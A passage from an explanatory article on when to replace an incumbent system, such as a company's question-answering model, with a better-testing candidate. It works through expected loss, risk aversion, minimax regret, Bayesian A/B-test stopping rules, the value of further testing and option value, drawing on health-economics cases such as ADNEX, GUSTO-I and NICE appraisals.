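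These figures don't fit the reported 74% probability of superiority. A normal distribution with that mean and interval gives a probability of about 64%, and rounding could raise it to 67% at most. The mismatch appears in both the 2023 preprint and the journal version. A risk-neutral hospital would choose ADNEX with either probability, but a cautious one might care whether the risk of adopting a worse test is 26% or 36%.

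The threshold is also unusual. Cruz and Korthauer set it at 41% because that was the share of patients in the data who had cancer, but this implies that missing a cancer is only 1.4 times as bad as treating a healthy patient as high-risk. In practice, doctors use ADNEX at thresholds from 10% to 40%, and its advantage over the hypothetical test is clear at the lower ones. By contrast, Sundar, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) studied a real replacement decision in the UK. In *Risk-prediction models in postmenopausal patients with symptoms of suspected ovarian cancer*, they compared ADNEX at a 10% threshold with RMI1, an older risk index. They recommended ADNEX as the new standard of care for these patients because it detected more cancers, despite some loss of specificity.

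At 41%, the two strategies are nearly equal. The published interval implies an expected loss of about 0.002 for switching to ADNEX and 0.005 for keeping the existing test, or two and five correctly identified cancers per thousand decisions. A hospital might well decide that an average gain of three per thousand isn't worth the disruption of a change. It would have the same reason to keep the old test if it knew the gain was exactly three, so the 26% wouldn't affect its decision.

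### Different reasons for caution

#### Risk aversion

People are risk-averse about money mainly because an extra pound is worth less to them the more they have. Someone with £500,000 would not usually stake it all on a coin toss for £1 million or nothing. Barnsley, Cubi-Molla and colleagues (2016), in *Uncertainty and Risk in HTA Decision Making*, asked whether the same reasoning should apply to NICE, which advises the British health service on which treatments to fund. NICE's methods guide tells its committees to be more cautious about a treatment when its cost-effectiveness is less certain. Barnsley and colleagues found little justification for this. Individuals seem to be only very slightly risk-averse about their health, and a health service that makes many decisions can expect its good and bad luck to even out. (A drug industry group commissioned the work, and drug companies stand to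 gain from less cautious committees.)

The company can estimate how much risk aversion should matter to it. Suppose each correct answer saves $5 and the company expects a million questions. Switching is worth $100,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $77,500. Barnsley and colleagues quote a UK Treasury formula in which the cost of such uncertainty is the variance divided by twice the income of those affected. If the company has $50 million, the cost is about $60, which is negligible compared with the average gain.

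Risk aversion matters much more when a failure could ruin the company. Suppose the candidate also brings a 1-in-1,000 chance of a data leak that would cost $45 million. Switching is still worth $55,000 on average, so a risk-neutral company should switch. But if the company values money on a logarithmic scale, the assumption behind the Treasury's formula, it should keep the incumbent, because switching is worse by the equivalent of about $14,000.

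This argument favours whichever system has the less dangerous range of outcomes. That is often the incumbent because it has a longer record, but an old system that no longer receives security updates could well be riskier. The team should also check that its severity weights don't already account for the danger. If managers gave a disclosure a weight of 100 partly because a single one might bankrupt the company, adding risk aversion would count that danger twice.

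The argument that luck evens out also has limits. If the company makes ten upgrades that each look like this one, and the errors are independent, the chance that the ten together make things worse is about 1 in 44,000. If the same gap between test results and performance in use affects all ten, and that gap has a standard deviation of 3 points, the chance is about 1 in 4. A former NICE committee member told Barnsley and colleagues of a related worry, that committees don't necessarily make many decisions and that some of those decisions are rather big.

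#### Regret and attachment to the present system

A manager may hate choosing wrongly. This is a reason to care about how far each choice might fall short of the best one, but it doesn't favour the incumbent. Ending up with a system that is 5 points worse than the alternative is an equally large mistake whether the manager kept it or switched to it.

Many people blame themselves more when a change goes badly than when leaving things alone goes badly. Barnsley and colleagues discuss the related tendencies to weight losses more heavily than gains and to overestimate the chance of very unlikely events. They see no justification for letting misjudged probabilities influence a funding decision.

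The managers can test themselves by imagining that the company already uses the candidate and someone proposes switching to the incumbent on the same evidence. If they would refuse to switch in either direction, they favor whichever system is in place. They may have a good reason, such as the work of retraining staff, but they should be able to name it.

#### Costs of change that nobody has counted

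Reluctance to switch often reflects real costs, such as updating other software that depends on the format of the incumbent's answers. The team should estimate these costs instead of relying on a general preference for the incumbent, because whether they justify keeping it depends on how many questions the company expects. A one-off cost of $50,000 outweighs the candidate's average advantage of $0.10 per question if the company expects fewer than 500,000 questions, but not if it expects more.

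Some costs also cannot be recovered. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* lists this as a reason to delay adoption while research continues, but notes that patients may receive a worse treatment in the meantime.

### Minimax regret

The expected losses so far have depended on a prior. Some economists prefer minimax regret, a criterion that doesn't need one. They call the loss from a choice in a given state of affairs *regret*. A decision maker using this criterion calculates each decision rule's average regret over repeated tests in every state that might be true, then picks the rule whose highest average is lowest.

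This is less pessimistic than maximin, which chooses the option with the best worst case. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) criticises maximin because it often can't separate the options. If both of the company's models could conceivably get every question wrong, each has a worst-case score of zero.

Suppose the team will switch if the candidate's measured lead is above some cutoff c, and the standard error is always 1.55 points. If the candidate's true lead is δ, and δ is positive, the team loses δ whenever the test leads it to keep the incumbent. Its average regret is

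δ × Φ((c − δ)/1.55)

where Φ again refers to the standard normal curve. With a cutoff of zero, the regret is largest when the true lead is about 1.2 points, where it is 0.26 points. Smaller leads cost less to miss, and the test rarely misses much larger ones. If the candidate is worse than the incumbent, the calculation is the same in reverse, and the largest regret is again 0.26 points.

Raising the cutoff protects customers from bad candidates but makes the team miss more good ones, which increases the largest average regret. The minimax-regret rule is therefore to use whichever system did better in the test. A team that switches only after a significant result has a cutoff of about 3.0 points. Its largest average regret is 1.59 points, six times that of the minimax-regret rule, and occurs when the candidate's true advantage is about 2.5 points.

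Economists call picking the better performer the "empirical success rule." Schlag and Stoye derived minimax-regret rules for finite samples in 2006 and 2009. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) notes that the minimax-regret and Bayesian rules both become the empirical success rule in a standard large-sample approximation. So Claxton's advice doesn't depend on accepting his approach to probability, at least when the two systems are in symmetrical positions.

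The agreement can break down when one choice could lose much more than the other. In the wide case from the first table of five outcomes, the team could lose at most 20 points by switching and 9 by keeping the incumbent. If those five outcomes are the only possible ones, minimax regret favours the incumbent, although switching has the lower expected loss, 4 points compared with 6. Minimax regret does not depend on how likely each outcome is, so it would still favour the incumbent if the 20-point loss had a probability of one in a million. A team that uses this criterion has to decide which disasters to treat as possible, and that judgement can matter as much as a prior.

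Minimax regret is more useful when further testing can't resolve the uncertainty. Suppose unlimited testing has shown that the candidate leads by exactly 2 points, but its lead in use might differ by up to 5 points in either direction, putting it between −3 and +7. Switching could lose at most 3 points and keeping the incumbent at most 7, so the minimax-regret choice is to switch. If the team can divide the questions between the two systems, sending 70% to the candidate limits the loss to 2.1 points. The economist Charles Manski analyses such divided choices in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). For planners who can't divide, one of his rules is to choose the option that would have received more than half.

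Economists have also made the regret criterion more cautious. Manski and Tetenov gave extra welfare a diminishing value, as in risk aversion. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* instead squares the regret, so that large mistakes count disproportionately. The best policy then gives the new treatment to only some people, and to a larger share as the evidence for it grows. This policy raised average regret from 0.159 to 0.209 in a simulation where the new treatment was better by one standard error. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) extends the approach to decision makers who care about a quantile of outcomes, such as how the worst-off tenth of people fare, instead of the average.

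### Stating caution as a number

Managers who still want stronger evidence before replacing a system can say how much stronger. They choose a weight, λ, for losses caused by switching, and switch only if

EL(keep) > λ × EL(switch)

If λ is 1, this is the risk-neutral rule. If it is 3, a correct answer lost by switching counts as much as three lost by keeping the incumbent. Tetenov studied a similar weighting in 2012, using minimax regret instead of expected loss. Since the two expected losses differ by the average lead, the rule can also take the form

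average lead > (λ − 1) × EL(switch)

The managers are therefore asking for a larger lead when a wrong switch would cost more.

The break-even λ is EL(keep) divided by EL(switch). An analyst can report it without knowing how cautious the managers are. The table gives examples, each in its own study's units.

| Comparison | Probability of superiority | EL(switch) | EL(keep) | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
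| Biopsy model against biopsy for everyone, 10% threshold | 97% | 0.000061 | 0.0101 | 165 |
| Company's paired test | 90% | 0.072 | 2.072 | 29 |
| Two content filters, 5% threshold | 87% | 0.28 | 5.12 | 18 |
| GUSTO-I heart attack model against treating everyone | 76% | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | 5 |
| Company's paired test, allowing for a gap between tests and use | 72% | 0.58 | 2.58 | 4.5 |
| ADNEX against the hypothetical test, 41% threshold | 64% | 0.0021 | 0.0051 | 2.4 |

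A manager with a λ of 10 would switch to the company's new model based on the paired test alone, but not after allowing for the gap between tests and use. The manager would also wait before switching to the heart attack model or ADNEX. If the reported 74% for ADNEX is right and the interval is wrong, its break-even λ is about 5 instead of 2.4.

When the posterior is normal, the break-even λ depends only on the probability of superiority. A λ of 2 requires a probability of at least 61%, a λ of 5 requires 74%, and a λ of 10 requires 82%. With a flat prior, a team that insists on significance at the usual 5% level is applying a λ of about 209. That team treats one correct answer lost by switching as equal to 209 lost by keeping the incumbent, a ratio few managers would defend.

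For other posteriors, λ contains information that the probability of superiority doesn't. The narrow and wide five-outcome cases both gave the candidate an 80% chance of being better, but the break-even λ is 11 in the narrow case and 1.5 in the wide one. A team that wants protection against rare disasters should therefore set a λ rather than a minimum probability.

The weight λ should express only the judgement, which some people hold on moral grounds, that harm from changing a system is worse than equal harm from leaving it in place. A manager who distrusts the test might misuse λ by asking for a value of 30 when the posterior is too narrow. It would be better to widen the posterior, because the team can then discuss how large the gap between tests and use is likely to be and collect evidence about it. Switching costs belong in the net benefit, as the earlier $50,000 example shows.

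A λ above 1 also makes the choice depend on which system was deployed first. With a λ of 40, the company would keep the incumbent after the paired test. If it had deployed the candidate first, it would keep the candidate on the same evidence, and with much more confidence.

The managers should choose and record the weight λ before they see the results, so that they can't demand certainty only from the candidates they dislike. Barnsley and colleagues interviewed two former committee members, one of whom said that committees sometimes ignored uncertainty when they liked the way a decision was going and discussed it more when they didn't. Two people are a small sample, but the temptation is easy to recognise.

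### Caution on behalf of other people

A patient who prefers a familiar treatment to one that is only probably better chooses for herself, but the company's managers choose for all their customers, whose interests may differ from their own. If the managers switch and the candidate gives someone's details to a stranger, everyone will know who made the decision. If they keep the incumbent, nobody is likely to blame them for the questions it gets wrong that the candidate would have answered correctly. Managers may therefore want a high λ to avoid blame rather than to protect customers.

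Barnsley and colleagues noticed a similar imbalance at NICE. The people they interviewed focused on the harm from wrongly approving a treatment, although wrongly rejecting one also harms patients.

For ordinary mistakes about opening hours or payments, the same customers gain if the candidate is better and lose if it is worse. It's hard to see why they would want the managers to count correct answers lost by switching many times more than correct answers lost by keeping the incumbent. They might have a better reason for caution if they had built routines around the incumbent or could not detect the candidate's mistakes. The managers could ask them, but should mention both the risk that the candidate is worse and the risk that the incumbent is.

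Suppose the company receives 100,000 questions a month. If the paired test is a fair guide to real use, keeping the incumbent means about 2,000 fewer correct answers a month on average, or 12,000 over half a year. A manager whose λ is above 29 is asking customers to give up those answers to avoid a 10% chance that the new system is worse. If it were worse, it would give about 730 fewer correct answers a month than the incumbent, on average.

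## When to stop testing and decide

Managers who find the evidence too weak can ask for more tests, but they need a rule for when to stop. Website owners have long faced this problem with A/B tests, which show each visitor one of two versions of a page at random and keep producing results for as long as they run.

### The threshold of caring

Stucchio (2015), in *Bayesian A/B Testing at VWO*, describes a rule based on expected loss, written for a company that sells A/B testing software. The tester first chooses a "threshold of caring", ε, which is an expected loss too small to worry about. The test then runs as follows:

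1. Show each version to randomly chosen visitors and record the results.
2. From time to time, update the posterior and calculate the expected loss of choosing each version.
3. If either expected loss is below ε, stop and choose that version. Otherwise, return to step 1.

After the company's paired test of 1,000 questions, the candidate leads by 2.0 points and switching has an expected loss of 0.07 points. The team stops and switches if its threshold is 0.1 points, but keeps testing if it is 0.05. If the lead stayed at 2.0 points, the expected loss would fall below 0.05 after about 200 more questions.

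Testing takes far longer when the two models are closer in performance. If their scores stayed exactly equal, the team would need about 38,000 questions to reach a threshold of 0.1 and 153,000 to reach 0.05.

Stucchio's formula compares the threshold ε with the loss averaged over all outcomes, including those in which the choice is right, though he describes ε as the loss to expect if the choice is wrong. In the company's case that average is 0.07 points, but if the candidate is worse, the average loss is about 0.73 points. A manager who set the threshold at 0.1 because a tenth of a point doesn't matter might be surprised that the rule lets the team stop testing here.

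The car-sales website Autotrader has used Stucchio's approach for several years. Hayden and Armitage (2025), in *Straightforward Bayesian A/B testing with Dirichlet posteriors*, explain that Autotrader's teams are meant to take less risk with big changes that affect the most important measures, and can take more with small ones. The teams often want a change for reasons such as consistent branding, and only need to know that it won't do much harm.

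### Simulations of the rule

In *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) simulated 5,000 tests to check whether the rule keeps losses down to the chosen threshold. Each test compared a web page's response rate with a fixed standard of 50%. The page's true rate varied from test to test, mostly between 44% and 56%, and the simulated analyst could look at the results up to 1,000 times. The average loss equalled the threshold when the analyst's prior matched the true spread of response rates, but exceeded it when the prior was flat.

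Stucchio considers it acceptable to start from a silly prior because the evidence will eventually correct it, but his rule can end the test before enough evidence has arrived. If the company's earlier normal prior, with a standard deviation of 2 points, is right, the expected loss of switching is 0.10 points, over a third higher than a team with a flat prior would calculate. To reach a threshold of 0.05, the team would need about 430 more questions instead of 200. Autotrader also uses a uniform prior, but this matters less there because even a small test can include millions of recorded events.

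*Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) compares how Stucchio's rule and several others, including one based on the Bayes factor, behave when the new version is no better than the old one. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the versions differ, averaged over a prior for the size of the difference, divided by the probability of the data if they don't. If there is no difference, the chance that the Bayes factor ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%, however often the analyst checks it.

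The simulated analyst checked the results after every 50 observations per version, up to 5,000. When the new version was better, the difference was 0.2 standard deviations.

| Stop when | New version adopted although it was no better | Average observations per version when it was better |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of superiority is above 95% (flat prior) | 30% | 185 |
| Expected loss is below 0.02 standard deviations (flat prior) | 50% | 85 |
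| Bayes factor is above 20 (normal prior) | 2% | 502 |

Adopting a version that is exactly as good as the old one does no damage if the change is free, so a rate of 50% is less bad than it looks. Schultzberg and Frånberg therefore ran another simulation in which every adoption added a fixed cost. In 70% of the tests the new version had no effect, and in the rest its effect came from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. Each test could run to 1,000 observations per version. A wrong choice added a loss equal to the true difference between the versions.

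Stucchio's rule adopted about half of all new versions and had the lowest average loss when adoption itself added no loss. A rule that required a Bayes factor above 2 adopted about 18%, and it did better than Stucchio's rule once each adoption added a loss of 0.003, roughly 2% of the average size of a real effect. Stricter rules did best when each adoption added a larger loss.

The comparison puts expected loss at a disadvantage in two ways. It ignores the cost of testing, which favours rules that test for longer, and it counts a cost of adoption that Stucchio's rule can't take into account. A team should subtract any adoption cost from the candidate's net benefit before calculating expected loss. If switching costs the company the equivalent of half a point, the expected loss of switching rises from 0.07 to 0.14 points, and the team would keep testing even with a threshold of 0.1.

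But including the cost would not have fixed the rule in this simulation. With a threshold of 0.02, the rule stops the test long before there is enough data to tell whether a new version is worth an extra 0.003. The threshold has to be small compared with the costs the team cares about.

The 70% figure also suits websites better than language models, because many changes to a page probably have no effect. A small change to a model's instructions might well have no effect either, but two separately trained models that disagree on 24% of questions are unlikely to be equally accurate.

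### Spotify's case against Bayesian testing

In September 2026, Spotify used these results to explain why it has not added Bayesian methods to its testing (*Why Spotify Is Not Using Bayesian A/B Testing*). It mainly objects that the usual default in commercial tools, a flat prior with a threshold on the probability of superiority, is no better than checking a p-value repeatedly until it is low enough. Only particular versions of Bayesian methods can handle repeated looks and many measures of success, and those versions are difficult to maintain. Spotify's teams also share their results widely, so a second kind of statistics would cause confusion.

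Schultzberg and Frånberg work at Spotify, which sells a conventional testing platform, and Spotify's *Why not Bayes?* makes a similar case to its customers. But the company concedes that Bayesian results are easier to interpret, that a well-fitted prior gave the most accurate estimates in its simulations, and that Stucchio's rule is optimal if adopting a useless change has no downside.

The warning about many measures of success applies less to a team that combines benefits and harms into one net benefit, because the team then tests only one number.

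#### Repeated looks

Repeated looks certainly cause trouble for conventional tests. Maharaj and colleagues examined 2,089 real A/B tests and found 308 that were significant by an ordinary test but not by a method that allows for continuous checking. (Some of the 308 may have been real effects, because that method needs more data.)

Bayesians reply that the posterior depends on the data and the prior, not on how often anyone looked. If the prior is right, the expected loss is also right and needs no correction. Spotify accepts that the posterior remains valid but calls this a narrow guarantee. The simulations by Maharaj and colleagues support both sides. A thousand looks did no harm when the prior was right, but the losses exceeded the threshold when the prior was flat.

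Waiting for the Bayes factor to reach a threshold limits false alarms even if the prior is poor, but it can take a lot of evidence. If real differences between the company's models have a standard deviation of 2 points, its paired test gives a Bayes factor of only 1.03. The candidate would need a lead of 3.0 points on 1,000 questions to reach a Bayes factor of 2, and 5.2 points to reach 20. A team that required either threshold would keep testing a model that is probably better.

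The right limit depends on the costs. Schultzberg and Frånberg worked out the best policy for one published model of a product launch. The model includes the effect on customers during the test, the benefits afterwards and a fixed cost of launching. With their example figures, launching was best once the Bayes factor exceeded about 0.42, so it could be best even when the data slightly favoured no difference.

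*A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (Goldberg and Johndrow, 2017) describes how teams at eBay often modify a feature that has failed a test and then test it again. If the modifications make no difference, the analyst should pool all the tests. Suppose the company's candidate trailed by 1.5 points on an earlier set of 1,000 questions, its developer adjusted it, and it then led by 2.0 points on a new set. The pooled lead is 0.25 points and the expected loss of switching is 0.32, over four times the figure from the second test alone. If the adjustment was substantial, the earlier test should count for less.

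#### Where the prior comes from

Spotify's strongest point is that a prior fitted to past experiments can be unreliable. It may need some 200 experiments, and few companies have replaced a language model 200 times. The records can also be biased in ways that more data won't fix. In one simulation with ten measures of success, a prior based only on past winners led to false alarms in about 20% of tests, compared with 7% for a correct prior. Adding more past winners did not solve the problem. A company that keeps records only of the upgrades it adopted would make the same mistake.

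Spotify also warns that a badly fitted prior can give worse estimates than a conventional sequential test. Schultzberg and Frånberg found that a prior that mixed two different programs of experiments had a mean squared error of 10.4 (in thousandths), compared with about 6 for the conventional test. But the prior based on past winners beat the conventional test, with an error of 4.5.

A simple normal prior, set without data from past experiments, had an error of 3.0, close to the best possible prior's 2.7. The comparison somewhat favored the simple prior, because its standard deviation happened to equal the true effect. Still, a team with only a few past upgrades could probably get much of the benefit from a rough prior.

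Goldberg and Johndrow fitted a prior to eBay's tests from 2016 and used it to find the most profitable rule for adopting new features. The best cutoff was a one-sided p-value of about 0.45, far more lenient than the usual 0.05. The average feature made things very slightly worse, so a new one needed only a small measured lead to be worth adopting. For normal distributions, the best cutoff for the measured lead is

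cutoff = −μ × σ²/τ²

where μ is the average true lead of past candidates, τ is the standard deviation of their true leads, and σ is the standard error of the test. If the company's candidates were 1 point worse than the incumbent on average, with τ at 2 points and σ at 1.55, it should require a lead of 0.6 points.

#### Selection among many candidates

The best of several candidates tends to have an exaggerated lead, as in the earlier example of eight equal models. Spotify agrees that an informative prior reduces this problem, but points out that most teams get no correction because they use the default prior, which is usually flat.

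If the prior for the lead is normal and centred on zero, the corrected lead is

corrected lead = measured lead × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The figures above give a factor of 0.625. Suppose the team tests each candidate against the incumbent on a fresh set of 1,000 questions, and the candidates' true leads average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Candidates tested | Average measured lead of the winner | Average true lead of the winner |
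|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 |

Multiplying the measured lead by 0.625 gives the right average in every row, so the team doesn't need to correct further for the number of candidates. This works only if the prior is about right. If the true leads had a standard deviation of 1 point, the correct factor would be 0.29, and a team that used 0.625 would still overestimate the winner's lead by a factor of two.

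Shrinkage can also change which candidate wins. Suppose one candidate leads by 2.0 points on 1,000 questions and another leads by 3.0 points on 200. Shrinkage reduces these leads to 1.25 and 0.75 points, so the team should prefer the first candidate even though its measured lead is smaller.

### What another test is worth

Stucchio's rule takes no account of what more testing would cost or how much it would reveal. A fuller rule uses the expected value of sample information (EVSI), which is the expected gain from a further test of a given size, before subtracting its cost. An analyst can estimate it by simulation:

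1. Draw a possible true state from the present posterior.
2. Simulate the results of the new test in that state.
3. Update the posterior with those results and choose the system with the highest average net benefit.
4. Record the true net benefit of that choice.

The analyst repeats this many times, averages the recorded net benefits, and subtracts the average net benefit of the best choice without the new test.

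For two systems and a normal posterior, there is a formula. Let m be the size of the present average lead, s its standard deviation, and σ the standard error of the new test on its own. Then

EVSI = v × φ(m/v) − m × Φ(−m/v), where v = s²/√(s² + σ²)

This is the earlier formula for expected loss with v in place of s. The quantity v measures how far the new test is likely to move the average lead. If the test is so large that σ is almost zero, v is close to s and the EVSI is close to the value of perfect information.

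The team should continue testing if, for some size of test,

N × EVSI > cost of the test + cost of the delay

where N is the number of times the organisation expects to use the chosen system before it next replaces it.

Suppose the company expects a million questions, a correct answer is worth $5, and each test question costs $0.25 to run through both models and grade. The table starts from the paired test with a flat prior and leaves out delay.

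| Extra test questions | Expected gain in correct answers | Value | Cost of test | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | less than $1 | $25 | −$25 |
| 1,000 | 146 | $730 | $250 | $480 |
| 2,000 | 306 | $1,530 | $500 | $1,030 |
| 4,000 | 460 | $2,300 | $1,000 | $1,300 |
| 10,000 | 597 | $2,980 | $2,500 | $480 |

The best of these tests has 4,000 questions. A test of 100 is almost worthless because the incumbent would have to win it by more than 20 points to change the team's mind. A team that considered only one small batch at a time would therefore stop too soon. (The table assumes that the team completes each test. The option to stop early would make the larger ones somewhat more valuable.)

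The cost of delay can easily exceed these gains. At 100,000 questions a month, keeping the incumbent during the test costs the company about $10,000 a month in lost correct answers, so the $1,300 gain from the best test would cover about four days of delay. Teams building AI features want to skip slow A/B tests and rely on offline tests alone, as Spotify notes in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* (2026).

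#### The heart attack model again

*Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2025) estimated the value of more data for the heart attack model, again starting with 500 American patients and a 2% threshold. Data from another 1,000 patients had an EVSI of 0.00101 true positives per decision, about four fifths of the value of perfect information (0.00125). Across the United States, that comes to 806 more true positives a year, or 39,500 fewer unnecessary treatments. Enlarging the new study beyond 4,000 patients added little.

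These figures depend heavily on the prior. The model flagged 41 of the 43 patients who died and spared 147 of the 457 survivors from treatment. On these counts, using the model beats treating everyone by 0.0020. But the flat prior for the model's sensitivity in effect adds one death that the model caught and one that it missed, which raises the estimated share of missed deaths from 4.7% to 6.7% and cuts the model's lead to about 0.0002. More data then looks valuable because the two strategies are almost tied. In the group's 2023 study, which used the bootstrap and had the same 0.0020 lead, even perfect information was worth only 400 true positives a year.

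Sadatsafavi and colleagues deliberately propose no rule for choosing the size of a study. Health economists choose the size that maximizes the study's value to the population minus its cost, but this requires measuring both in the same unit, and a true positive has no agreed price. The company can use the health economists' rule because it has put a price on a correct answer.

### Why a fixed threshold is only a shortcut

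The leader's expected loss is also the value of perfect information, so Stucchio's rule ends testing when even a perfect test would be worth less than ε per use. This is sensible if ε reflects the cost of testing, and a team can set it by dividing the cost of a useful test, including delay, by the number of future uses. If the test costs as much as 200 correct answers are worth, the threshold should be 0.2 points for 100,000 questions, 0.02 for a million and 0.002 for ten million. A company that used 0.1 points for every product would test its high-volume products too little and its low-volume products too much.

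Even a well-chosen threshold doesn't reflect how much the next test is likely to reveal. Suppose another team has tested two models on 74,000 questions and both got the same score. The team's expected loss is 0.07 points, the same as the company's. But another 4,000 questions would be worth only 163 correct answers per million to that team, compared with 460 to the company, because they would add little to the team's existing evidence.

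Under this rule, a team could also go on testing indefinitely. When the company allowed for a gap between tests and real use, the expected loss of switching was 0.58 points. Even with unlimited test questions, the loss would fall below a threshold of 0.1 only if the candidate's lead turned out to be at least 4.3 points. More testing would be a waste, because the EVSI of unlimited questions of the same kind is only 0.07 points.

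## Switching costs, reversal and the value of waiting

A team that switches can't recover the money it spends on switching, and it keeps learning about the candidate afterwards. The calculations so far compare the two systems once, using the evidence available at the time, and at most subtract a switching cost. That is enough if switching is cheap or the team will learn nothing more, but a one-time comparison can lead the team to switch too early if switching is expensive and the team will soon know much more.

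### A twelve-month example

Suppose the candidate has a 0.6 probability of being better than the incumbent by 3 units of net benefit a month, and a 0.4 probability of being worse by 3. The organisation plans to replace whichever system it has after 12 months. Switching to the candidate costs 2 units and switching back costs 5. After one month the team will know whether the candidate is better, either from using it or from testing it while the incumbent stays in place.

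In a one-time comparison, the candidate's average lead is 0.6 a month, or 7.2 over the year. Subtracting the switching cost leaves 5.2, so the team would switch. But this assumes that the team would keep a bad candidate for the whole year and has to choose today.

| Plan | If the candidate is better | If it is worse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch now, with no way back | 34 | −38 | 5.2 |
| Switch now, go back after a month if it is worse | 34 | −10 | 16.4 |
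| Test for a month, then switch if it is better | 31 | 0 | 18.6 |
| Keep the incumbent all year | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is the best plan. It gives up one month's gain if the candidate is better, but if the candidate is worse, it avoids losing 3 units in use, 2 on switching and 5 on going back. The option value of waiting is 2.2 units over a reversible switch and 13.4 over an irreversible one. The test is worth running if it uses up no more than that.

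The two plans that allow for learning differ in only two ways. Switching now brings the first month's expected gain, which is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3, or 0.6. It also means paying to switch and to go back if the candidate turns out worse. (If the candidate is better, the team pays the switching cost under either plan.) The team should therefore switch now only if

first month's expected gain > P(worse) × (switching cost + reversal cost)

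Here the gain is 0.6 and the right-hand side is 0.4 × 7, or 2.8. If going back is impossible, or costs more than keeping the worse system, the loss over the remaining months replaces the reversal cost.

The rule doesn't depend on how long the candidate would stay in use. Five years of use could bring a much larger total benefit than one year, but the choice between switching today and switching next month would be the same.

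With a gain of 0.6, the two costs would have to total less than 1.5 to justify switching at once. At the current costs, the candidate would need a 77% probability of being better, compared with 53% in the one-time comparison. The higher threshold does not reflect risk aversion, since every figure is a plain average.

#### Slow, unreliable and impossible tests

If the test takes three months but one month of use would show which system is better, waiting is worth only 15.0 and the team should switch now. If testing and use take equally long to show this, the gain from switching now grows by 0.6 a month and passes 2.8 during the fifth month.

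The test also has to be accurate. Suppose it is equally likely to be right whether the candidate is better or worse, and a month of use would still show for certain which system is better. If the switch can be reversed, the test has to be right about 90% of the time for waiting to be the better plan. If it can't, 60% is enough. A team that can easily reverse a switch has less reason to wait for a mediocre test.

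Sometimes a team can find out whether the candidate is better only by deploying it, for example when nobody knows what customers will ask a more capable assistant. The team then learns nothing by waiting, so it must choose between switching, worth 16.4 units, and keeping the incumbent, worth zero. Switching would be worthwhile even if the candidate had only a 23% chance of being better, because the team would keep a good candidate for a year and a bad one for a month. That conclusion depends on the loss from a month of bad service being no more than the 3 units assumed.

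### Option value in economics

The idea comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher objected to the habit of replacing uncertain quantities with single figures. Claude Henry published a related argument, the "irreversibility effect", the same year. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) sets out the basic model. A planner can develop a piece of land now, or leave it wild and decide again later, when the benefits of each use are known. Development is permanent, so if the planner develops now, later information can't change the decision.

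The option value of leaving the land wild is

E[max(develop later, preserve)] − max(E[develop later], E[preserve])

This option value has the same form as the EVPI, but it applies to the later decision and exists only if the planner has kept that decision open. In the 12-month example where the switch can't be reversed, switching after a month is worth 31 or −35, an average of 4.6. If the team first learns whether the new system is better, it gets 18.6 on average, so the option value is 14.0. Waiting forgoes the first month's expected gain of 0.6, so it beats switching now by 13.4.

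Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* defines option value as the gain from being able to postpone an investment rather than having to invest now or never. Fisher argues that this definition is formally equivalent to the Arrow–Fisher–Henry one. In this example, the Dixit–Pindyck measure is 13.4, which differs slightly from the Arrow–Fisher–Henry measure. Fisher's proof cancels terms that are equal only if waiting is better even without learning, but here a team that expected to learn nothing would do better to switch at once (5.2 compared with 4.6). Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, had already distinguished the Arrow–Fisher–Henry measure from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

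Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and will make one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 this year, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the firm should wait, although it should build if the choice were now or never.

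If the firm waits, it loses a year of sales. If the factory cost less than $642, those lost sales would outweigh the benefit of waiting, and the firm should build at once. Pindyck also notes that some firms can't wait, for example because a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

### The York framework

A health service has the same problem when it approves a treatment that needs new equipment or staff training. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*, developed a framework for these decisions at the University of York. NICE can approve a treatment, approve it while research continues, allow it only within a research study, or reject it. The framework reaches one of these decisions through seven questions:

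1. Is the treatment cost-effective on average, on present evidence?
2. Would approval commit significant costs that the health service can't recover?
3. Does more research seem worthwhile?
4. Could that research still take place after approval?
5. Will time resolve other uncertainties, such as a fall in price or the arrival of a rival treatment?
6. Are the benefits of the research greater than its costs?
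7. Are the benefits of approving now greater than the costs, including lost evidence and money that can't be recovered?

If the answer to the first question is no, the fourth becomes whether the research could take place *without* approval.

Claxton and colleagues conclude that being cost-effective on average is necessary but not sufficient for approval. A treatment that is ahead on average may still need to be limited to research or rejected for now. But the health service should approve a treatment with research, even if it is behind on average, when researchers can learn what they need only from widespread use and the knowledge is valuable enough. The candidate with a 23% chance of being better is in the same position.

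#### A treatment for angina

One case study by Claxton and colleagues is enhanced external counterpulsation (EECP), a machine-based treatment that relieves the symptoms of stable angina, a chronic heart condition. It costs £4,744 per patient and adds about 0.24 years of good health. That works out at £19,391 per year of good health, just below the £20,000 limit they use. If the health service used EECP for ten years, the treatment would add 1,405 years of good health, after subtracting the health that the same money could have bought elsewhere.

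The only trial measured quality of life for just 12 months, so the researchers had to ask five experts how long the benefit was likely to last. The probability that EECP is cost-effective is only 43%, but it is ahead on average because its possible gains are larger than its possible losses. Perfect information would be worth 9,287 years of good health, more than six times the expected gain.

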